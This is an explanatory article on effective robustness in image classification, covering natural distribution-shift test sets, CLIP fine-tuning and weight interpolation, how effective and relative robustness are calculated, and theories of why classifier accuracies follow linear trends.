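# Effective Robustness: Measuring the Gains from Weight Interpolation, and Where the Measure Misleads

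## Why compare a model's accuracy under distribution shift with a prediction?

Effective robustness measures how well a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, performs on data unlike its ordinary test data. Classifiers lose accuracy when the pictures change, but those that do well on ordinary pictures also tend to do well on changed ones. Effective robustness separates these two effects by counting only the accuracy a model reaches on the changed pictures beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced the measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* after testing 204 models. It has since become the standard measure for testing the claim that averaging a pretrained model's weights from before and after its adaptation to a task preserves the robustness it had at the start.

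### Test accuracy and distribution shift

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting its weights (the millions of numbers that determine its output) until its labels agree with the given ones. They then measure its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, on a test set they kept out of training. The most common benchmark is ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training pictures. Researchers use its validation set as the test set, which has 50,000 pictures according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024).

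People care about a model's test score because they expect it to predict accuracy on future pictures from the same distribution, meaning pictures taken, found and selected by the same process. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, point out that nearly all empirical evaluation in machine learning depends on this assumption. The assumption doesn't cover a change in that process, called a distribution shift, after which the old score may be a very poor predictor of accuracy.

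Researchers can create a synthetic distribution shift by editing pictures, for example by adding blur, noise or fake snow. ImageNet-C, a synthetic test set, applies 19 corruptions at five strengths to the ImageNet validation pictures. A natural distribution shift comes from differences in how people collected real, unedited pictures. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts poorly predicts robustness to natural ones. Across the models in their study that had special training or extra data, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to one natural shift was only 0.24. This report covers natural shifts. Reference accuracy is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set for the task, and shifted accuracy is its accuracy on the differently collected pictures.

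### One lemon, five more test sets

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) shows sample images of one class, lemon, from ImageNet and from five other test sets that share some or all of its classes. The label means the same thing in all six, but the images were collected in different ways.

ImageNet-V2 is the closest to the original because Recht and colleagues tried to repeat the original procedure. They collected new pictures from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked out those that showed the class in question. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the fraction who chose it was its selection frequency. The team then sampled ten pictures per class, 10,000 in all, so that the selection frequencies resembled those of the original set. Accuracy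 still fell by 11 to 14 points. When they used the most frequently chosen pictures instead, average accuracy was 2.1 points *above* the original, so much of the difficulty depends on the selection frequency of the pictures.

Researchers disagree about how large the V2 shift is. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that the accuracy drop shrinks to 3.6% after correcting for statistical bias in how V2 was created. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* classifies V2 as an in-distribution test.

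ImageNet-R (R for "renditions") contains the kinds of images that ImageNet's original annotators were told to reject, such as paintings and drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues searched for them mostly on Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "origami" and "tattoo". Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results, and graduate students checked them again. The set has 30,000 images but only 200 classes, partly because artists depict some things, such as strawberries, more often than others, such as radiators, and partly because few annotators could tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier. ResNet-50, a widely used network, correctly labels 92.1% of ordinary ImageNet images in these 200 classes but only 36.1% of the renditions.

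ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Haohan Wang and colleagues built it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) by searching Google Images for "sketch of" and the class name, with results limited to black and white. They took 100 results per class, deleted the wrong ones by hand and kept 50. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from this set, without the mirrored duplicates, so good results on both are not quite independent.

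For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid 5,982 people to take new photographs of objects in their own homes. A phone app assigned each worker a room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations. It showed no example pictures, to avoid influencing the choice of object. The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs, covering 313 household classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Six well-known ImageNet classifiers lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy on these shared classes. For one of them, accuracy differed by 15 to 20 points between the best and worst backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, which links much of the loss to the factors the app varied.

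Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by downloading pictures from sites including Flickr and the wildlife site iNaturalist, then discarding every picture that ResNet-50 classifiers got right. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 were left. A second filter, which limited how often any one misclassification could appear, cut them to 1,452, and the team chose 80 by hand. The finished set has 7,500 pictures in 200 classes. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scores about 2% on it. The team's graduate students scored about 90%.

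People have checked the labels in all five sets, and Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which humans did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. An ideal classifier would therefore lose almost no accuracy under these shifts. Any comparison must also allow for classes missing from the shifted sets, because choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. Careful studies therefore compute the reference accuracy and the shifted accuracy on the same classes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, restricts a model's answers to ImageNet-R's 200 classes on both the renditions and the ordinary pictures.

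### Pretraining on captions, then fine-tuning

Until about 2021, most models that researchers ran on these test sets had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the similarity between the two lists for the real pairs and lowers it for every other combination of image and text.

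A model trained this way can classify pictures with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. To sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a lemon." The text encoder converts each sentence into numbers, the image encoder does the same with the picture, and the model picks the class whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. Sentences help because bare class names can be ambiguous ("crane" can mean a machine or a bird), and this simple template added 1.3 points on ImageNet. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% there, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's labelled training pictures. "Zero-shot" refers only to that task's data, and CLIP's own training data very likely included many pictures of lemons.

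CLIP drew attention for its behaviour under distribution shift. Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on natural shifts by up to 75%.

A user with a particular task will usually want more accuracy than zero-shot use provides. The standard way to get it is fine-tuning, which continues training the pretrained model on labelled examples of the task. End-to-end fine-tuning changes every weight in the classifier. A variant that takes less compute freezes the image encoder and changes only the last layer, a linear classifier that converts the encoder's output into a score for each class. Wortsman and colleagues applied both methods to a large CLIP model, with ImageNet as the task. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

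| Test set | Zero-shot | Last layer fine-tuned | All layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |

The table is best read across each row, because some test sets have fewer classes and are therefore easier. That is part of why zero-shot CLIP scores higher on renditions than on ImageNet. Fine-tuning adds nearly ten points on ImageNet and about six on its near-replica V2. Accuracy falls on the other four sets, by more than 12 points on ImageNet-A when all layers are fine-tuned.

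Somebody who fine-tunes a model for real use normally sees only the first row, because the test data come from the same place as the fine-tuning data. The other rows approximate what happens once the model is in use. Hendrycks and colleagues, in the ImageNet-R paper, mention health workers in Thailand who found that a classifier for diabetic eye disease, which its developers had tuned in the laboratory, did worse in the field. They could not have predicted this from a good score on the reference data. Wortsman and colleagues found that two fine-tuning runs that differed only in learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ended 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under shift.

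### Averaging the weights

The zero-shot model is better on most of the shifted sets and the fine-tuned model is better on ImageNet. Both have the same architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and one can average them. This is weight interpolation, and Wortsman and colleagues call their version WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. With θ₀ for the zero-shot weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the new model has the weights

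$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The mixing coefficient α, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the fine-tuned weights in the average. At α = 0 the average is the zero-shot model, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned model. If a weight is 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, α = 0.25 sets it to 0.3. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original model. Trying another α requires more testing but no more training.

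If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, both models have the same image encoder. Because the last layer is linear, averaging its weights gives exactly the same class scores as running both models and averaging their scores. This is no longer true when fine-tuning changes all the layers, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a network no better than an untrained one. But the zero-shot and fine-tuned models share a starting point, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high everywhere on the straight line between their weights. They also report gains in robustness, but whether those gains are real depends on how one measures robustness.

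### Why shifted accuracy alone will not do

Accuracy on shifted pictures is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because a model can score higher on them by being a better classifier in general. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The first scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model's shifted accuracy is one point higher, but its accuracy falls 14 points under the shift, while the first model's falls 5. Most people would call the first model more robust.

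CLIP gives a real example of such a pair. On ImageNet-V2, the fully fine-tuned model scores 76.8% and the zero-shot model 70.5%. The fine-tuned model's lead is 6.3 points, down from 9.6 on ImageNet.

The number of points lost is not a good measure either. A program that guesses at random scores about 0.1% on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, so it loses nothing even though it is useless. Among trained models, the loss also varies with accuracy. In the tests by Recht and colleagues, AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the most accurate model they tried fell 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%. The smaller loss came with higher accuracy, so it is weak evidence that the model is especially resistant to shift.

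Taori and colleagues compare each model's accuracy under distribution shift with what one would expect of an ordinary model at the same reference accuracy. ResNet-152, a standard network, scores 78.3% on ImageNet and 67.0% on ImageNet-V2. A new model with about the same two scores is no more robust than expected. If it scored 78% on ImageNet but 72% on V2, its ImageNet accuracy would not explain the extra five points, which are what effective robustness measures. Expected accuracy rises with reference accuracy, so the fine-tuned CLIP model's 76.8% on V2 is compared with a higher prediction than the zero-shot model's 70.5%.

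## How is effective robustness calculated?

Calculating effective robustness, written ρ, requires a rule that predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its reference accuracy. Taori and colleagues run many ordinary classifiers on both test sets, fit a line through the results, and use that line as the rule for any further model.

### Choosing the baseline models

The accuracies of the baseline models determine the line. In the 2020 study, the baseline models were 78 "standard models", which were trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000-class training set and whose developers had not tried to make them robust. They include AlexNet, with 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and a version of the much newer EfficientNet, with 84.7%.

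Without this spread in accuracy, many different lines would fit the baseline models about equally well, and any prediction beyond their range is an extrapolation. Researchers who lack weak models therefore make some. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, trained networks on fractions of the training set to get a range of accuracies. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, added very weak classifiers from scikit-learn, a general software library.

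The fit excludes models that use a robustness technique, because they would pull the line towards themselves and hide part of the effect being measured. The choice of baseline models is still a convention, and a different choice can change a model's ρ.

### Matching the classes

Both accuracies must cover the same classes, so for ObjectNet the reference accuracy comes only from the ImageNet validation images of the 113 shared classes. Researchers call this class subsampling, though Shi and colleagues note that it involves no random sampling. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy is 16 points higher on the 200 classes in ImageNet-R than on all 1,000, so the baseline models and the model under test must be evaluated on the same subset.

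Two test sets in the 2020 study, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, needed an extra step because their video frames are labeled with broad classes. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 30 and YTBB-Robust has 24, each covering several ImageNet classes. An ImageNet classifier has no score for a broad class, so Taori and colleagues used the highest score among the ImageNet classes that class covers. The match between classes can be very poor. For example, the ImageNet classes used for "person" in YTBB-Robust are baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver.

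CLIP avoids the problem because its class descriptions can use the test set's own class names. Radford and colleagues found that this raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5%, with most of the gain on a few test sets. The gain comes from better-matched labels, so it isn't evidence that CLIP handles changed pictures better.

### Fitting the line

Each baseline model now has two accuracies, which make one point on a plot with reference accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. For most natural shifts the points lie close to a straight line once one rescales both accuracies with the logit:

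$$\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The fraction x/(1−x) is the odds of a correct answer, or the number of right answers for every wrong one. At 50% accuracy the odds are 1 and the logit is 0. At 90% the odds are 9 and the logit is 2.20. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves a model's errors, is about as large a change in logit as going from 50% to 67%.

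Linear regression then finds the slope w and the intercept b that bring the line closest to the points, by the sum of the squared vertical distances. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, the baseline trend is

$$\beta(x) = \operatorname{expit}\big(w \cdot \operatorname{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \operatorname{expit}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function expit is the inverse of the logit, so β(x) is an accuracy. On the shifted set, the predicted odds of a correct answer are the reference odds raised to the power w and multiplied by e to the power b. With w = 1 and b = 0, the shift leaves accuracy unchanged. With w = 1 and b = −0.5, it multiplies every model's odds by 0.61. If w is below 1, better models lose a larger share of their odds.

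Subtracting the prediction from the actual shifted accuracy gives the effective robustness of a model f:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{reference}}(f)\big)$$

The logit is a practical choice, and other scales are possible. Andreassen and colleagues compared three scales on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 by R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. R² was 0.996 with the logit, 0.995 with the probit (a similar function based on the normal distribution, which Recht and colleagues had used earlier), and 0.984 with unscaled accuracies.

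Taori and colleagues also fitted the line separately for each shift. The r² was 1.00 for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and for the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames, and 0.83 for the YTBB-Robust frames. They attribute the poor fit on YTBB-Robust to badly matched classes and perhaps to the small size of the video sets. ImageNet-A needed two lines because its trend bends at ResNet-50's accuracy.

### A worked example

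Suppose the fit gives w = 0.9 and b = −0.5, which are invented values but close to real ones. A model scores 76% on the reference set and 70% on the shifted set. The table compares it with a second model that has a reference accuracy of 90% and lies equally far above the line on the logit scale.

| Step | Model at 76% | Model at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of reference accuracy | 1.153 | 2.197 |
| Multiply by 0.9, subtract 0.5 | 0.537 | 1.478 |
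| Convert back: predicted shifted accuracy | 63.12% | 81.42% |
| Actual shifted accuracy | 70.00% | 85.66% |
| Logit of actual shifted accuracy | 0.847 | 1.787 |
| Distance above the line, in logits | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| Effective robustness ρ | 6.9 points | 4.2 points |

Both models are 0.31 logits above the line, so their odds of a correct answer on the shifted set are 1.36 times the predicted odds. But one has a ρ of 6.9 points and the other 4.2, because the fit uses logits and the subtraction uses percentage points. Near the top of the scale, the same step in logits covers fewer points. The model at 90% would have to score 88.3% on the shifted set, 0.54 logits above the line, to reach a ρ of 6.9.

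Another way to compare the models is by the share of predicted errors each one avoids. The line predicts a 36.9% error rate for the model at 76%, which avoids 19% of those errors, and an 18.6% error rate for the model at 90%, which avoids 23%. The model at 76% is therefore more robust in percentage points, the model at 90% is more robust by the share of errors avoided, and the two are equal in logits. The definition of ρ uses percentage points, but nothing about robustness makes that the correct scale. Values of ρ can be safely compared only between models with similar reference accuracy. This is a problem for studying fine-tuning, which raises reference accuracy, because ρ would shrink somewhat even if the distance in logits stayed the same.

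For the real shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, Andreassen and colleagues report w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896, fitted to the models that Recht and colleagues had tested. ResNet-152 scores 78.3% on ImageNet, so the fitted line predicts 66.7% on V2. The model actually scores 67.0%, so ρ is about 0.3 percentage points. Taori and colleagues, who used a larger set of baseline models, report 0.27.

The same line gives predictions for the two CLIP models that Wortsman and colleagues compared. The zero-shot model scores 76.6% on ImageNet, so the line predicts 64.7% on V2. It actually scores 70.5%, so its effective robustness is 5.8 points. The fully fine-tuned model scores 86.2% on ImageNet, and its 76.8% on V2 is just below the predicted 76.9%, so it has no effective robustness on V2.

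Some researchers divide shifted accuracy by reference accuracy instead of fitting a line. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, calculated both measures, averaging over the five shifted sets from ImageNet-V2 to ImageNet-A. Both measures ranked zero-shot CLIP models first, CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet second, and models trained only on ImageNet last. The ratio needs no baseline models, but it doesn't remove the influence of reference accuracy. Models on the invented line above all have zero effective robustness, yet one with 76% reference accuracy keeps 83% of its accuracy and one with 90% keeps 90%. The two measures agreed in *Interpreting CLIP* because the differences between the groups were large.

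### How uncertain is the result?

Both accuracies are estimated from a finite number of pictures, so Taori and colleagues gave each one a 99.5% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, the range of true accuracies compatible with the number of correct answers. For a model that scores 70%, the interval extends about 1.3 points either way on the 10,000 pictures of ImageNet-V2 and nearly 4 points on the 1,109 pictures of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The error in ρ should usually be smaller, because all models are tested on the same pictures. If the sample happens to be hard, the baseline models also score lower, and the line drops with them.

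The team estimated the line's uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew a random sample of the standard models with replacement, so that some came up more than once and others not at all, and fitted a line to it. They repeated this 1,000 times. The band that contains 95% of the lines shows how much the prediction depends on which standard models happened to be in the set. It can't show how the prediction would change with a different kind of baseline model.

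Neither interval describes how far individual models scatter around the line. Standard models can have a nonzero ρ, although Taori and colleagues write that a model without special robustness properties has a ρ of 0. In their ImageNet-V2 results, the standard network GoogLeNet has a ρ of 1.0 and a large standard ResNet has −0.9. A new model with a ρ of 1 on this test set could therefore have no special robustness properties.

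### Relative robustness

A model can have a high ρ and still perform poorly. A ResNet-50 in the same list, trained on blurred pictures, scores only 31.9% on ImageNet but has a ρ of 1.3 on ImageNet-V2. The most accurate model in the study, at 88.3%, has a ρ of 1.1.

Taori and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, relative robustness, for an intervention, meaning any change that someone makes to a model or its training. If f is the model without the intervention and f′ the model with it, then

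$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

τ is the gain or loss in accuracy on the shifted pictures. Suppose an ordinary model on the invented line scores 76% on the reference set and 63.1% on the shifted set, and a new training method lowers these to 65% and 60%. The line predicts 51.4% for a model at 65%, so ρ rises from 0 to 8.6 points. But τ is −3.1, because the model now gets fewer shifted pictures right than before. Now suppose a bigger network moves the model along the line to 90% and 81.4%. Then τ is 18.3 points but ρ is still 0, because the higher reference accuracy explains the whole gain. Taori and colleagues require both numbers to be positive before they call an intervention useful.

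Adversarial training shows why this matters. During adversarial training, each picture is altered slightly in a way that is likely to make the model misclassify it, and the model has to learn the right label anyway. The team tested such models on the two video sets. The reference accuracy was measured on one chosen frame from each video. For the shifted accuracy, a video counted as correct only if the model correctly classified that frame and every one of up to 20 similar frames nearby.

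Adversarially trained models looked good on this test, with an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. An ordinary ResNet-50 was available for comparison, so τ could also be calculated for the adversarially trained versions of that network. They averaged a ρ of 4.3 and a τ of −8.5 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and a τ of −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. They lost less accuracy from one frame to the next than their starting accuracy would suggest, but they started so much lower that the ordinary network was still right more often, even under the strict rule.

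The value of τ depends on which model is used as the baseline without the intervention. The choice is obvious for a ResNet-50 with a changed training method, but less obvious for CLIP, which is not a modified version of any ImageNet classifier. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compares CLIP with standard ImageNet models. Zero-shot CLIP models had higher effective robustness than these models on natural shifts, and higher relative robustness on every natural test set except ImageNet-V2. If fine-tuning is the intervention and zero-shot CLIP is the baseline, the figures from Wortsman and colleagues give a τ of +6.3 on V2, while ρ falls by about six points. Reporting only one of these numbers could make fine-tuning look like a clear success or a clear failure.

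### What the 2020 study found

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 existing ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. They describe this as 100 times larger than earlier work. Most of the conditions were synthetic, made up of 38 types of image corruption at five strengths, but the main results concern seven natural shifts: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, and both a single-frame test and a strict frame-by-frame test on each of the two video sets.

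Besides the 78 standard models, the study covered 86 models with a robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. (These figures add up to 194, not 204.) The robustness techniques included adversarial training, changes to the architecture, and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures).

Hardly any of the techniques moved a model off the line on the natural shifts from one dataset to another. Among the models that used one and scored above 76% on ImageNet, the highest ρ on ImageNet-V2 was 0.75, lower than GoogLeNet's with no technique. A few kinds of augmentation helped on YTBB-Robust. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had a ρ of 5.4 and a τ of 6.3 there, but its ρ on ImageNet-V2 was −0.2.

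The exceptions at high accuracy were models trained on far more data. On ImageNet-V2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of 2.1. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5, and Noisy Student, an EfficientNet also trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google, had 1.1. These gains are small. With the extra data, Noisy Student lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. That expected loss is an extrapolation, because Noisy Student's ImageNet accuracy of 88.3% is higher than any baseline model's.

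More data did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million pictures had a ρ of −0.23, and another network, trained partly on a much larger version of ImageNet, had −1.35. To isolate the effect of the amount of data, the team trained models on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet, and then on 500, 250 and 125 of its classes. The smaller training sets gave lower accuracy, but the models stayed on the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes it as an important property of the measure that changing the size of the training set doesn't affect ρ as long as the pictures come from the same distribution. The 2020 experiments support this less strongly than they may seem to, because they only made ImageNet smaller. Taori and colleagues allowed that more data might start to help only once a model's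 accuracy on the original distribution is close to its ceiling.

The results were different on ImageNet-R, which was added in an appendix. Models with extra data had ρ values as high as 29.1 points. One adversarially trained model had a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7, so it passed both tests. DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by altering the inside of an image-processing network, reached a ρ of 11.2 in combination with another method. The figures for extra data are hard to interpret because nobody outside the company knew how many paintings and cartoons were among the billion Instagram pictures. Training on cartoons gives a model an advantage on ImageNet-R that has little to do with coping with unfamiliar images.

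The study appeared at NeurIPS in 2020, and Taori and colleagues noted that Djolonga and colleagues had reached similar conclusions with 40 models at about the same time. For a while, a model that scored a point or two above the line was remarkable. As late as 2021, Andreassen and colleagues called models with a ρ above 1 "exceedingly rare" and named zero-shot CLIP as the most notable example. The 2020 study provided little information about zero-shot models like CLIP, which had not learned the task from ImageNet's images.

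## Why do models follow a common trend, and when do they not?

Effective robustness is useful only if ordinary models lie close to one trend, so that a distance from it means something. Theory alone does not guarantee this. The classical result limits how far a model's accuracies on the reference distribution D and the shifted distribution D′ can differ:

$$|\mathrm{acc}_{D}(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

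Here d measures how different the two distributions are. If d is 0.2, the inequality allows a model with 80% reference accuracy to score anywhere from 60% to 100% on the shifted data. Two such models could therefore differ by 40 points, but experiments have often found a much tighter pattern.

### The evidence for a line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations, some partway through training. The models ranged from modern neural networks to much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image. Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes. The team plotted both accuracies on the probit scale and fitted a line for each shift.

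| Reference set | Shifted set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another repeat | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite pictures from 2002–2013 | Pictures from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
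| YCB-Objects, computer-rendered objects | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |

The fit was looser on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Pretrained models also followed a different line there from models trained from scratch.

The team then checked what moves a model along the line. With CIFAR-10.2 as the shifted set, they varied model size and the training algorithm's settings, tested networks after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and trained on random samples of between 1% and 80% of the training set. Accuracy changed a great deal, but the original line still fitted with an R² of 0.99 in each experiment. Four other shifts gave the same result. These are the ordinary ways of making a classifier better or worse, so subtracting the accuracy the line predicts removes their effect.

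Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, every model trained in the ordinary way, by minimising average error on the reference distribution, should score within one percentage point of the fitted curve. They present their experiments as evidence for this, not proof. The one-point margin gives a rough scale for ρ on ImageNet-V2. ResNet-152's ρ of 0.3 points is well within the margin, while zero-shot CLIP's 5.8 is far outside it.

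The restriction to trained models matters because it is easy to build a program that leaves the line. For example, a program could start with a classifier on the invented line from the worked example, with 90% reference accuracy and 81.4% shifted accuracy. For each picture it flips a coin, and on tails it replaces the classifier's answer with a random guess among 1,000 classes. This program scores about 45.1% on the reference set and 40.8% on the shifted set. The line predicts 33.7% shifted accuracy, so ρ is 7.1 points. Mixing two classifiers' answers produces accuracies on the straight segment between theirs, and the baseline trend, converted back from the logit scale, curves below that segment. Relative robustness τ is about −41 points because the program is much less accurate on the shifted set than the original classifier. Apart from such mixtures, Miller and colleagues knew of no model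 trained only on reference data that departed substantially from the trend on these shifts.

### A simple setting that produces a line

To explain the pattern, Miller and colleagues replaced pictures with the simplest data that show it. Each example is a list of d numbers, x, and belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1. The examples of one class form a round Gaussian cloud centred on a point μ, and those of the other class form a cloud centred on −μ. The clouds have standard deviation σ in every direction. A distribution shift changes both the centres and the noise:

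$$\mu' = a\,\mu + c\,\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\,\sigma$$

The factor a scales the class mean, γ scales the noise, and c is the distance the mean moves along Δ, a random direction of length 1.

A linear classifier has a list of weights θ. It multiplies each number in x by its weight, adds up the products and answers with the sign of the total. Its accuracy depends only on how far the class centre lies from the decision boundary, relative to the noise. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ⁻¹ is the probit,

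$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{D}(\theta)\big) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

Putting the shifted centre and the shifted noise into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)\big) = \frac{a}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{D}(\theta)\big) + \frac{c}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term on the right is a straight line with slope a/γ. The second is the classifier's deviation from it, and its last factor is the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d. Theorem 1 in the paper makes this exact. If θ is independent of Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

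$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)\big) - \frac{a}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{D}(\theta)\big)\right| \le \frac{c}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

Suppose a = 0.7, c = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1. For a classifier with 90% accuracy on the reference data, the line predicts 81.5% on the shifted data. For 95% of random shifts, the bound keeps the classifier's accuracy within about 3.6 points of that prediction when d = 100, and within about 0.1 points when d = 100,000. In the team's simulations with 100,000 dimensions, both linear classifiers and nearest neighbours followed the predicted line, although the theorem doesn't cover nearest neighbours.

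The theorem explains why a line can appear and what sets its slope, but not the intercept seen in real data. Its line passes through 50% accuracy on both test sets, which is chance level with two classes. The line for ImageNet-V2 has an intercept of about −0.49 on the logit scale, so a model at 50% on ImageNet would score about 38% on V2. Miller and colleagues offer the setting as a starting point for a theory, not as a description of real images.

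The argument depends on the classifier being independent of Δ, which holds if the training data contain no information about the direction of the shift. Pretraining on other data can break this assumption, because those data may resemble the shifted pictures. If pretraining gave the classifier in the example above a cosine of 0.5 with Δ while its reference accuracy stayed at 90%, its shifted accuracy would rise from 81.5% to about 87.4%, a ρ of nearly six points. In this setting, ρ measures how closely a classifier's weights align with the shift, so a high ρ could come from a general ability to cope with change or from earlier exposure to this particular change.

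Pretraining doesn't always have this effect. Miller and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or on the satellite images, and these networks stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning fell on a different line, closer to equal accuracy on the two test sets. Neither CIFAR-10 nor its replicas had influenced these models, so their smaller drop in accuracy suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10. They still lost some accuracy on the replicas, which suggests that the replicas are also somewhat harder for current methods. Two zero-shot CLIP models lay only slightly above the ordinary line.

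### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the trend without assuming a particular data distribution. They start by observing that image classifiers tend to get the same images right. Suppose that three classifiers score 60%, 70% and 80% on the reference set, and that each gets right everything the weaker ones do. The middle classifier's lead over the weakest then comes from one group of images, and the best classifier's lead over the middle one comes from another. If the shift changes the frequency of both groups by about the same factor, the gaps between the three accuracies stay in proportion, and the three points lie roughly on a line.

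Neither a perfect order among the models nor a moderate shift is enough alone to produce a common trend. If the shift quadruples the share of the first batch, from 10% to 40%, and removes the second batch, the three classifiers might score 50%, 90% and 90%. The middle one is then 20 points above the line through the other two, although the models are perfectly ordered. A moderate shift can also break the trend if the classifiers err independently. Mania and Sra construct an example with the same reference accuracies, in which the shifted accuracies are 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, and the middle classifier is 16 points off the line. If the three had been ordered, the same amount of shift could have moved it by at most 5.5 points.

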